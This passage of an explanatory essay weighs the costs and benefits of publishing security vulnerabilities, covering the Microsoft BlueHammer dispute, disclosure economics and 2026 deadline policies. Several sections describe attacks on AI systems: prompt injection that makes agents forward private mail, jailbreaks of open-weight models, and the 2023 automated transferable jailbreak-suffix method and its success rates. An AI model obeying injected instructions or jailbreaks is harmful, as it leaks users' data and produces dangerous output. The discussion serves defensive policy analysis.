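Microsoft responded on 27 May in *A shared responsibility* (2026). It maintained that nobody had shared the details with it before publication, and called such releases "never justifiable". It also said its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity". Many researchers took this as a threat to prosecute people for publishing. Four days later, according to SC Media's *Microsoft denies legal action against researchers after slamming BlueHammer publisher*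 (2026), Microsoft denied that it would take legal action over security research. It still reserved the right to work with the police when someone broke the law and harmed its customers.

The two sides disagree about what happened before publication. Simpson reports that the researcher claims to have sent Microsoft the vulnerabilities and exploits first. The researcher also says Microsoft deleted the account they used to report bugs. *Policy Pulse* describes the releases as retaliation for Microsoft's handling of earlier private reports, including a demand for a video of an exploit before it would assess a report. Both sides could be partly right if the researcher had reported other flaws and then given up on the process, but outsiders can't check this.

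Microsoft also owns GitHub, where the researcher had posted the exploits, and the researcher says Microsoft deleted that account too. Microsoft has an obvious interest in removing working attacks on its customers, but Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft security analyst who didn't fully support the releases, objected that GitHub still hosted exploits for competitors' products. A researcher who depends on one vendor both to report flaws and to publish them can lose both channels in the same dispute.

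Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the six releases as a reminder of what happens when vendors overreach with legal threats or break their commitments. But legal threats don't seem to explain these releases, since Microsoft mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit only after all six were public. At most, the threat may have contributed to later ones. Constantin (2026), in *The researcher Microsoft threatened just dropped a seventh Windows zero-day*, reported another release two weeks after Microsoft's post, just hours after the company's monthly security update and about a month before the next regular one. More followed in August and, according to Slashdot's *Windows 0-Day Dropped By Disgruntled Researcher Hands Hackers System Rights* (2026), in November.

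The threat did more visible damage to Microsoft's relations with other researchers. Within a day of the post, dozens described their own bad experiences with the company's reporting process. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, predicted that the post would make researchers less willing to trust Microsoft.

Simpson, a former federal prosecutor, cites an NTIA survey in which 60 per cent of researchers said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a vendor. The survey dates from 2016, before chatbots like ChatGPT, and it measured what people said they might do. In the same survey, 92 per cent had used some form of coordinated disclosure, and 70 per cent expected regular updates from the vendor. Those who went public had often done so after communication broke down. A promise not to sue would not have fixed that, and it would not have addressed most of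 the complaints about Microsoft, which were about how it handled reports.

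## Does publishing an attack help defenders more than attackers?

Publishing an attack tends to help defenders more than attackers when a fix exists and users install it quickly. The benefit is smaller when the fix is incomplete, and there may be none when nobody can repair the product. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary software, and some of the best measurements are about twenty years old.

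### The case for publishing

In a 2007 essay defending full disclosure, Schneier argued that vendors see a vulnerability as a public relations problem because it mostly harms their customers, and that researchers can get the flaw fixed by making that problem worse. He recalled that vendors used to ignore private reports and that some threatened to sue the people who sent them.

On this view, even coordinated disclosure depends on the possibility of full disclosure. A vendor hurries to fix a privately reported flaw because the researcher could publish it. If researchers gave up that option, vendors could safely ignore them again.

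Publication also lets users protect themselves before a fix arrives. A company that learns its AI agent can leak e-mail may disconnect the agent from its mailboxes for a few weeks. Other developers can check whether they have made the same mistake. In 2026, Cloudflare fixed the flaws that Check Point had found but didn't publish an advisory, so developers who ran their own copies of Cloudflare's software had no chance to protect themselves.

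Secrecy also protects users only if attackers don't already know about the flaw. Attackers look for flaws too, and they don't announce what they find. If they already know about one, publishing it adds little risk for users and lets users learn about the threat.

### The case against

Rescorla makes the most careful argument against disclosure in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004). Suppose a researcher is the first to find a vulnerability. If the researcher reports it, the vendor releases a fix and an advisory, and attackers learn about the vulnerability from the advisory. Many users install the fix months late or never, so attackers break into their machines. If the researcher tells nobody, those break-ins happen only if an attacker later finds the same vulnerability.

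Rescorla expressed this as an inequality. Let P be the cost of break-ins after the vulnerability becomes public, S the extra cost while only a few attackers know about it, and r the probability that an attacker rediscovers it. Disclosure lowers the expected cost only if

r × (S + P) > P

If r is 10 per cent, S has to be more than nine times P. Rescorla thought S was probably much smaller than P, because only a few attackers know about a secret vulnerability and heavy use soon exposes it. Some observers at the time estimated that a vulnerability leaked about a month after attackers found it.

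To estimate r, the chance that someone else finds the same vulnerability, Rescorla examined a public vulnerability database. If researchers were using up a product's supply of vulnerabilities, they should find fewer as the product aged. The rate of discovery fell slowly at most, and possibly not at all, which suggests that the supply is so large that two people rarely find the same vulnerability.

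Rescorla also tested an assumption that favoured disclosure, that attackers would eventually find every vulnerability. Disclosure still did badly because it brought the harm forward. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, meaning that people value avoiding a loss this year 3 per cent more than avoiding it next year, disclosure is worthwhile only if a vulnerability would cost at least 12 per cent more when an attacker finds it first than when a researcher does. At a discount rate of 12 per cent, it would have to cost about 52 per cent more.

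Many attackers only copy others' attacks. Rescorla cites work by Browne and colleagues, who found that break-ins stayed fairly rare while only a description of a vulnerability was public, but rose dramatically once somebody released a tool to exploit it.

The weakest part of the argument is the low estimate of r. In June 2004 Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that, in his experience, researchers tend to find the same bugs as other people. Rescorla replied that the question needed more study. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, treats the rate of rediscovery as the key to whether Rescorla was right. AI probably raises that rate because many people can now search the same code with similar models, and the Linux maintainers already assume that it does.

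Two other things have changed since 2004. Phones and browsers now mostly update themselves, which lowers P and strengthens the case for disclosure, as Rescorla said it would. But many language models run only on the developer's servers. Rescorla noted that finding vulnerabilities might be worthwhile if vendors could fix them without revealing them, but doubted this was possible for installed software, because attackers were rumoured to work backwards from the patch. A developer that changes a hosted model gives attackers no patch to study. The main reasons to tell the public are then that customers may need to check for past theft and that other developers may have the same flaw.

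Rescorla limited his conclusion to routine reports of familiar kinds of vulnerability, and thought research into new classes might well be worthwhile. His argument would not cover the first demonstrations of prompt injection, but it might cover later reports of the same kind of attack, such as yet another instruction hidden in a web page.

### Why vendors patch late

Rescorla asked whether anyone should disclose a vulnerability, while *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) assumes disclosure and examines when it should happen. In its model, a vendor chooses when to release a patch, and a body acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, chooses when to publish the vulnerability.

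A vendor saves money by patching slowly, but users lose money while they wait. Let C be the cost of producing the patch by a given date, and L the users' losses. The best date for society minimizes C + L. The vendor bears only a fraction λ of the users' losses, through lost sales and a damaged reputation, so it picks the date that minimizes C + λL. Because λ is usually less than one, the vendor usually patches later than is best for society.

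In an invented example, a vendor can patch a vulnerability in 30 days for $30,000 or in 60 days for $15,000. Users lose $1,000 a day until the patch arrives, and the vendor bears a quarter of that. If someone publishes the vulnerability before there is a patch, the users' losses rise to $10,000 a day.

| | Patch on day 30 | Patch on day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of producing the patch | $30,000 | $15,000 |
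| Users' losses if the vulnerability stays secret | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Total cost to society | $60,000 | $75,000 |
| Cost to the vendor | $37,500 | $30,000 |
| Cost to the vendor if CERT/CC publishes on day 30 | $37,500 | $97,500 |

In the model, a vendor with no deadline takes 60 days to patch, although 30 would be better for everyone combined. If CERT/CC announces that it will publish on day 30, waiting becomes far more expensive, so the vendor patches in time and no one is harmed by early publication. But if CERT/CC published on day 10 and the vendor still needed 30 days, users would lose $210,000, so the model doesn't support publishing every flaw immediately.

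Arora, Telang and Xu also considered what happens when some users can protect themselves with a workaround, such as switching off a feature. CERT/CC can then publish sooner, because early publication does less harm on average. But users who can't apply the workaround may be worse off. With AI agents, for example, a bank's security team could disconnect a vulnerable tool the same afternoon, but a small law firm might not know it had one.

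Under the model, developers may be slow to fix jailbreaks because the victims are often not their customers, so λ could be close to zero. Outside pressure would then matter more than it does for ordinary software. But publishing the jailbreak would also expose people who never chose the product and have no patch to install, so private pressure from a regulator or large customers might be safer.

### What happened to patches and attacks

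Rescorla complained in 2004 that there was no good evidence that embarrassment makes vendors improve. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang later provided some in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors patched before and after a vulnerability became public. Disclosure raised the chance that a vendor would release a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Vendors also patched severe vulnerabilities faster, and open-source projects patched faster than companies selling closed software.

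This is good evidence that disclosure speeds up patches, though researchers didn't choose at random which vulnerabilities to publish. Some may have published because a patch was nearly ready, which would make the effect look larger than it was. Faster patches also didn't necessarily make users safer, since attackers may have been faster too.

In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) compared attacks on vulnerabilities that were secret, public but unpatched, or public and patched. On average, the patched ones attracted the most attacks. Attacks jumped when a vendor patched a vulnerability that had been secret, then gradually declined. If the vulnerability was already public, attacks fell after the patch but slowly increased later.

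The jump in attempted attacks after a patch for a secret vulnerability fits Rescorla's account of attackers who learn from the announcement. But attempts against patched computers usually fail. Together, the two studies suggest that disclosure pushes vendors to act and also helps attackers find the flaw. Whether users are safer overall depends on how quickly they install the patch.

Whether publishing an attack helps defenders more than attackers also depends on how easily attackers can find vulnerabilities themselves. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a contest between vendors, users and a hacker, and concludes that disclosing vulnerabilities can be the best policy only when searching for new ones takes the hacker little effort. If searching takes a lot of effort, disclosure reveals a vulnerability the hacker would probably never have found.

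AI has made vulnerabilities much easier to find. In a 2026 Black Hat keynote, Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University described how a team that included undergraduates used OpenAI's models to find about 1,000 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. According to WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), the team found them faster than it could write proper reports with proposed fixes. On the hacker model, this ease of discovery is an argument for disclosure. But the Arizona team thought the disclosure process was already broken because it often increases risk. Both views could be right if AI helps attackers exploit published vulnerabilities as much as it helps them find new ones.

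### What attackers exploited in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on 30 September 2026, reports that vendors and researchers disclosed 5,045 vulnerabilities in January and 10,740 in August. Google observed attackers exploiting only 0.23 per cent of the year's disclosed vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

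The low percentage is less reassuring than it looks, because attackers can choose the most useful vulnerabilities and a single one may let them into thousands of organisations. One of the exploited vulnerabilities, discovered by an AI agent called Hacktron, was in BeyondTrust's remote-support software, which technicians use to control other people's computers. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more did so within seven. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google considers such cases an early indicator, not yet an established trend.

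The order of events is better evidence about publication than the percentage is. Security researchers call a vulnerability a zero-day if attackers exploit it before the vendor knows about it, and an n-day if they exploit it after it becomes public. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) gives Google's monthly averages for both years. The last row of the table is the difference between the other two rows.

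| Exploited vulnerabilities per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days | about 2.5 | about 7 |

In both years, attackers found most of the exploited vulnerabilities before the vendor did, as advocates of publication would expect. But n-days, the vulnerabilities that worried Rescorla, account for more than half of the increase. Google says it is possible that attackers are using language models to turn patches, announcements and published exploit code into working attacks.

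Google counted more than 1,500 disclosures of vulnerabilities in AI software in 2026, including 782 in the frameworks that developers use to build and run agents. It could confirm that attackers had exploited only a handful of AI-related vulnerabilities. One was in LiteLLM, which passes requests between applications and models, and two were in Langflow, a tool for building agents.

Infosecurity Magazine adds that Google had not yet seen any zero-day exploitation of AI infrastructure. The confirmed attacks therefore seem to have come after the vulnerabilities were known, which is consistent with attackers copying published work. But Google may have missed earlier attacks, since investigators recognise an attack more easily once they know which vulnerability to look for.

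The security company VulnCheck counted nearly 500 exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). Google counted far fewer, 141 in eight months. VulnCheck also found 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had discovered with AI help, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 per cent. CyberScoop (2026) reports that this was about the same as the rate for all vulnerabilities disclosed in that period. The two companies evidently use different evidence or definitions, so comparing VulnCheck's 1.3 per cent with Google's 0.23 per cent doesn't show that AI-discovered vulnerabilities are more dangerous.

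These figures cannot show whether publication causes attacks. Nobody knows how many of the exploited vulnerabilities attackers would have found anyway, or how many of the unexploited ones they would have used if vendors had not received a report. Publicity and exploitation may also have a common cause, because both researchers and criminals prefer widely used products. An experiment could isolate the effect of publication by publishing a random half of a set of similar vulnerabilities and keeping the rest secret, but no vendor's customers would want to be in the group that faced more attacks. Monthly totals are also so small that one busy criminal group can change them noticeably.

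Counts of exploited CVEs are an especially poor measure of how often attackers use prompt injection. Google notes that flaws in hosted services often get no CVE, and an injection against a hosted assistant may leave no trace except an odd-looking e-mail. Help Net Security says attackers have used prompt injection against agent frameworks such as Flowise and Langflow, and in 2025 Google called such attacks on its Gemini assistants rare, but neither gives a rate. Developers could estimate one by searching their logs for known injections, but they would miss any wording their filters don't recognise.

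### Can defenders use the information?

Attack data can't settle the question, so it helps to ask what each side could do with a particular disclosure. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes the factors to consider. A disclosure helps attackers less if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or lack the skill to use it. It helps defenders more if it gets more people working on a solution, if an effective solution exists, and if that solution is easy to deliver to everyone who needs it.

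By these criteria, publishing an ordinary software vulnerability tends to help defenders, because the vendor can often write a complete patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key locks, published by a researcher in 2003, that let someone with an ordinary key to a building work out how to make the key that opened every door. There was no simple fix short of replacing the system, and locksmiths would have had to visit every affected building. Locksmiths called the researcher, who came from computer security, irresponsible.

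Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mainly about AI research that criminals could misuse, such as programs that generate fake news or imitate voices. They thought publication would favour defenders less there than in computer security, because society can't patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. The answers to the same questions also vary between flaws in language-model products.

When the flaw is a bug in an agent's software, the lessons of ordinary software mostly apply. The developer can usually add a missing check, and companies can learn from an advisory which version to install. Attackers can probably find the bug themselves, since framework code is often public. Publishing after the patch therefore favours defenders, provided they install it. Some don't, or install it too late, as the Langflow attacks showed.

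When a prompt injection has no complete fix, some parts of a disclosure help defenders more than others. Attackers already know that agents may obey hidden instructions, so repeating the general warning gives them little. Defenders benefit from learning that a particular product reads calendar invitations and can send e-mail without the user's approval, because they can remove one of those abilities or require confirmation. The exact wording of the injection is less useful to them, since a filter that blocks it may miss the next version, but it is very useful to an unskilled attacker. Publishing the attack route and the remedy while withholding the wording therefore gives defenders most of the benefit.

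**A jailbreak of an open-weight model.** Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer can make the next version more resistant but can't recall the copies people already have. As with the master keys, knowing about the weakness doesn't give defenders a practical way to remove it. Someone who wants harmful answers can keep using the old copy indefinitely.

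Publishing such a jailbreak may also add little to the danger, because a person with the weights and some skill can retrain the model to stop refusing. People who can paste a prompt but can't retrain a model gain the most. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range of ability a "Goldilocks zone", where attackers can apply a piece of knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. Defenders also gain, because companies learn not to rely on the model's built-in refusals and governments get evidence about the risks of releasing similar models. They could get most of that benefit from the jailbreak's success rate in tests, without seeing the prompt.

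This reasoning assumes that the jailbreak works only on the open model. In 2023 researchers showed that some jailbreaks spread further.

### A transferable attack from 2023

Zou, Wang, Kolter and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* in July 2023. They used an automated search on open models to find strings of apparently meaningless characters that made the models comply with forbidden requests. The strings also worked on closed models whose weights the researchers had never seen. Success rates were almost 90 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, 66 per cent for Google's PaLM 2 and about 50 per cent for GPT-4, but only about 2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 2.

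Before publishing, the researchers told the companies that ran the closed models about the attack. They then released the paper, some examples and the code that searched for new strings. This revealed much more than a single jailbreak would have, because anyone with suitable hardware and some programming skill could use the code to generate more strings.

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" defended publishing its jailbreak method in full, arguing that the method was straightforward, that similar techniques had already appeared in research and that any determined team could have discovered it. The paper judged the immediate harm to be small because people were already sharing other jailbreaks. It argued that the danger would grow as companies gave language models more power to act, so it was better to expose the weakness early.

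The companies blocked the published strings, but this didn't remove the weakness, and Kolter told Wired that the team had thousands more strings. Other researchers soon proposed filters that detect meaningless text. Attack researchers then found ways to generate readable prompts that the filters would miss. The 2023 code became a common test for new defences, and in 2024 Zou and some of the same colleagues published a defence that interrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful material.

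The publication helped defenders mainly by starting years of research. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's 2026 results show that it produced no patch that solved the problem. Starting research is a weaker benefit than the one Schneier promised for ordinary software, but it fits Rescorla's exception for new classes of vulnerability.

The harm is harder to assess, because only the developers can see what people typed into closed models, and nobody can see what they typed into downloaded ones. The researchers' claim that others would have discovered the method is plausible, given the earlier work they built on. But an attack that a capable laboratory could reproduce may still be beyond some would-be attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most skilled attackers. They also reject the excuse that somebody else would soon have published the same work, and want researchers to ask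 what they would want the whole field to do.

The case for full publication was stronger in 2023 than it would be for a similar attack now. Chatbots had few tools then and were less useful to criminals, so a jailbreak usually produced only text that was embarrassing or available elsewhere. A general method for jailbreaking the strongest models of 2026 could help someone break into computer systems.

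### Publishing the class without the prompts

A researcher can also publish only part of an attack. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that AI researchers can release basic insights, detailed results, code, data, trained models or an easy-to-use tool, each of which helps different people. A skilled attacker may need only the insight, while an unskilled one needs the tool. Browne and colleagues' finding about break-ins suggests that withholding the tool can matter a great deal even after a description of the attack is public.

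Google did something similar in May 2026, when it reported that criminals had used AI to help them exploit a previously unknown vulnerability in an open-source system. According to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026), Google said the vulnerability came from a hidden assumption about trust in the login process and could let an attacker get around two-factor authentication. Google told the vendor but did not name the system publicly. Other developers could therefore look for the same kind of mistake in their own code, and attackers had no obvious target, but the system's users didn't know they were at risk.

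Critics of partial publication say that capable people can fill in the missing pieces. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version, partly to show that withholding it was futile. This showed that OpenAI couldn't keep the technology from skilled programmers, but many people who might misuse it could not have done the same work.

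Leaving an exploit out of a conference talk protects defenders less when language models can supply some of the skill needed to write it. If an attacker can give a model a patch and get back a working exploit, the omission may delay attacks by only a few days. It is less clear how much a model helps someone reconstruct a withheld jailbreak. An attacker can easily try thousands of variations on a downloaded model, but a developer that watches for repeated attempts on its own servers may notice and close the account.

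Withholding details also prevents honest readers from checking whether the attack works or whether the researcher has exaggerated it. This matters most when the researcher sells a defence, or when people disagree about severity, as Anthropic and the government did over Fable.

Researchers can reduce this drawback by giving the working prompts to the vendor, a coordinator and a few independent testers, and publishing the testers' results. In a public account of the calendar attack, for instance, researchers could name the product and the affected dates, report that the assistant forwarded private mail in 14 of 20 attempts, and explain which permission to switch off. An administrator could act on that the same day. An attacker would still have to find wording that worked, and each failed attempt would give the vendor another chance to notice.

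## How long should details stay secret?

In November 2026, Google's Project Zero and Anthropic both announced that they would cut the usual 90 days that vendors get before details of a vulnerability come out. Their main reason was that AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find a vulnerability while the vendor is still fixing it. Their new rules cover ordinary software and are harder to apply to language models, because a developer may never completely fix a jailbreak or a prompt injection.

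### Where the 90 days came from

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's products and in other people's. Google created it in 2014, according to Security Magazine. For more than a decade, its researchers had let vendors decide when to publish the details, and Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team therefore gave each vendor 90 days, after which it would publish the details even if there was no fix.

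A 90-day limit makes sense if a competent vendor needs weeks or months to write, test and ship a fix, and nobody else is likely to find the vulnerability in the meantime. Project Zero never fully relied on the second assumption. It wanted a deadline partly because attackers found the same vulnerabilities often enough to worry about, though three months of secrecy was tolerable only if this was fairly rare.

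The team soon caused controversy by publishing Apple and Microsoft vulnerabilities after the companies missed the deadline. In February 2015 it added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a patch, and stopped deadlines from falling on weekends and holidays, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported. Of the 1,927 reports between then and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period, and the team published the remaining 60 without a fix. It rarely made exceptions, but it kept Spectre and Meltdown, two vulnerabilities in computer processors, secret for 216 days.

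These figures show that vendors can meet a 90-day deadline, but not how much the deadline helped. Project Zero says one vendor responded 40 per cent faster over a seven-year period. It also accepts that some vendors fixed the flaws it reported ahead of flaws reported without a deadline, so some of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for other researchers' reports.

The team also changed when it publishes details after a fix. From 2020 it waited the full 90 days even if the vendor fixed the flaw on day 20, as Willis (2020) explained. It hoped vendors would finish early to give users time to install the patch, but they didn't speed up much. In 2021 it began publishing 30 days after the fix. The Verge's *Google Project Zero will give a 30-day grace period* quotes the team's plan to shorten both periods gradually, because cutting the 90 days to 60 at once would be "too abrupt and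 disruptive".

### The new deadlines

Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced Project Zero's new rule on 13 November. The team now publishes a vulnerability's details 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. That deadline falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The team has dropped the grace period and the extra 30 days after a fix. It still makes exceptions if attackers are already using the vulnerability, if someone else has published it or if the vendor asks for publication.

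Silvanovich argues that attackers with language models can work out a vulnerability from its patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days gave users "a false sense of secrecy". Project Zero also now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to argue with each vendor about whether a patch is complete. A fixed date lets it automate the process.

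Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later. For vulnerabilities Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, vendors get 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to involve a coordinator. According to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a vendor making progress can ask for 14 more days. Anthropic will also negotiate a longer period for software that is hard to update, such as systems that run critical infrastructure.

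The table shows when details come out under each rule.

| Rule | Vendor ships a fix on day 20 | Vendor ships a fix on day 47 | No fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | Day 50 | Day 77 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero now | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero from 2 February 2027 | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Project Zero from 3 January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Anthropic from 1 January 2027, high or critical severity | Some on day 20, the rest on day 50 | Day 30, or day 44 with an extension | Day 30, or day 44 with an extension |

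For the moment, Project Zero's change gives a fast vendor more secrecy than before. Only the later steps put pressure on vendors.

The two organisations disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* points out. Silvanovich says that severity affects how much harm a vulnerability does, not how likely attackers are to find it, so every vulnerability gets the same deadline. That claim about likelihood is doubtful if attackers look hardest for vulnerabilities that let them take over a machine. Even if it is true, a vendor with too few engineers should fix the most harmful vulnerabilities first, and Anthropic's two deadlines encourage that.

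### How much difference does rediscovery make?

A simple model shows why both organisations care so much about rediscovery. Suppose a researcher reports a vulnerability on day 0 and the vendor fixes it on day D. Until then, other people find it at a constant daily rate r. The chance that somebody else has found it by day t is 1 − e^(−rt). Adding up this chance over every day from 0 to D gives the expected number of days that the vulnerability is in other hands before the fix:

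D − (1 − e^(−rD))/r

The table uses two invented rates. At r = 0.002, someone else has about a 1 in 500 chance of finding the vulnerability on a given day. At r = 0.02, the chance is about 1 in 50.

| Day of the fix | Chance of rediscovery first, r = 0.002 | Expected days in other hands, r = 0.002 | Chance of rediscovery first, r = 0.02 | Expected days in other hands, r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
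| 90 | 16% | 7.6 | 83% | 48.3 |
| 60 | 11% | 3.5 | 70% | 25.1 |
| 30 | 6% | 0.9 | 45% | 7.4 |

If rediscovery becomes ten times as common, someone else knows about the vulnerability for almost seven weeks before a 90-day repair is finished, instead of about one week. Finishing the repair in 30 days shortens that to 7.4 days. Repairing a vulnerability three times as fast cuts the exposure by more than two-thirds because other people are less likely to find it and have less time to use it if they do.

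Nobody knows the real rate of rediscovery. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no figure. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company's bug bounty receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. The number of duplicates doesn't give the rate of rediscovery, and some of the increase must come from people sending more reports of every kind. Most people who send duplicates are also not attackers, though attackers can use similar tools.

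The rate probably isn't constant either. The PHP Foundation, which supports the programming language behind a large share of websites, had known since 2024 about the flaw underlying php2shell, but could not work out how anyone would exploit it. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif found a way, and OpenAI's researchers found it the same day, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. Both teams were working in the same programme with OpenAI's tools, so this is weak evidence of independent rediscovery. The security company Wiz is a better example, because OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits it with independently finding both PHP vulnerabilities, though Tom's Hardware credits it with only the second.

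A vulnerability may stay hidden for years and then become easy to find within weeks of a new model's release. An embargo that spans such a release is therefore riskier than one of the same length that doesn't.

### What if the fix isn't ready?

The formula assumes that the vendor ships a fix on day D, but a researcher's deadline only controls when the details come out. Suppose the researcher publishes on day 30 and the vendor doesn't ship a fix until day 90. At the higher rate, other people know about the vulnerability for an expected 67.4 days before the fix, compared with 48.3 if the researcher had stayed silent until then. At the lower rate, the figures are 60.9 and 7.6 days.

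So a shorter deadline reduces exposure only if enough vendors meet it. Suppose all vendors would take 90 days if allowed to, and under a 30-day deadline some finish on day 30 while the rest still take 90. The shorter deadline then reduces average exposure if more than 32 per cent of vendors meet it at the higher rate, or more than 89 per cent at the lower rate. Both thresholds are probably too low, because many more attackers learn about a vulnerability from publication than from a single rediscovery. But users learn about it too, and may be able to switch something off.

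The security researcher Marcus Hutchins doubts that the people fixing the flaws can keep up. He predicts in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that "eventually, the software maintainers are just going to burn out and give up". According to VulnCheck, 100,000 vulnerabilities had already been discovered in 2026 by then, more than double the total for 2025.

Silvanovich replied that volunteer-run projects had fixed every vulnerability Project Zero reported to them in 2026 in less than 30 days, except for one that took 31. That is impressive, but Project Zero writes unusually good reports. Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects by 2 November and knew of patches for only 629, or 12 per cent. Some of those reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed other vulnerabilities without telling Anthropic. Even so, many projects would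 probably miss a 30-day deadline if they had to handle all their reports at once.

Hutchins is also concerned about the total workload, which no single organisation controls. Suppose two volunteers can together fix one vulnerability a week. They can handle four reports with 30-day deadlines. If five organisations each send four reports in the same month, each request is reasonable, but about 16 vulnerabilities will become public without a fix. Anthropic promises to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending many reports, and to include a suggested patch where it can. This helps with Anthropic's own reports, but the maintainers have no such agreement with everyone else.

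Vendors also told Project Zero that a very short deadline might make them fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones, or give up on deadlines they could not meet. The gradual reduction is meant to avoid both problems. It gives vendors more than a year to prepare for the 30-day rule, whereas Anthropic announced its rule less than seven weeks before it was due to take effect.

### When the fix gives the vulnerability away

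Open-source maintainers often discuss a fix in public before they release it. In 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, found that this now leaves little time before attacks begin. Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, quotes Madhavapeddy's account of a patch to cohttp, a library that OCaml programs use to send and receive web traffic. Within about ten minutes of the patch appearing for discussion, Madhavapeddy's website was receiving requests that tried to reach files outside its public folders. Madhavapeddy would normally have expected such requests to start after a few days, and considered a release within a week or two reasonable.

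Madhavapeddy concluded that automated programs were watching public code for signs of new vulnerabilities. That is plausible, but the case is a single anecdote about attempted attacks. Most public websites constantly receive requests like these, so a few of them might have arrived by chance.

Project Zero had long regarded a public patch as equivalent to disclosure, because skilled attackers study patches. Attackers can now do this faster, and Silvanovich considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that they need no time at all. If so, an embargo on an open-source vulnerability ends when the patch becomes visible, whatever date the researcher and the maintainers agreed. Maintainers can respond by testing the fix in private and releasing it as soon as they show it to anyone. But they then lose the outside review that open-source projects normally rely on to catch mistakes.

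### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI used its experience with the PHP vulnerabilities to propose a process for critical vulnerabilities that affect many products at once. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the vulnerability and build a fix. They also use the strongest AI models to look for ways around the fix and for similar vulnerabilities.
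2. Organisations that protect many users get early access. A hosting company might test a temporary defence, for example.
3. The group brings in governments. For PHP this included the White House and CISA.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

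Maintainers decide which organisations hear about a vulnerability early, based on how many people each one protects, how long it needs and whether it can keep a secret. Each recipient gets only what it needs, which may be a complete exploit or a few warning signs to look for in its logs. The group reconsiders the timetable if the vulnerability leaks, if attackers start using it or if work on the fix stalls.

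The plan doesn't set a number of days, and OpenAI has asked maintainers and others how long the secrecy should last. The PHP case shows why it is difficult to choose a single number. The fix required major changes to the language's engine, and the release was due on 22 October, 72 days after the discovery. A strict 30-day rule, counted from discovery, would have made the details public about six weeks before the patch.

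Telling more people early also makes leaks more likely. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that the consultant who posted about the PHP vulnerabilities on Hacker News had heard there was no embargo from a contact, who had heard it from someone else. The security company Chainguard then published its version of the fix more than six hours early. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* adds that someone accidentally released a video of the exploit, and other people used the video and AI to work out the vulnerability. Four weeks later, another of Calif's findings, this time in Java, leaked before its planned date, as Hackaday reported.

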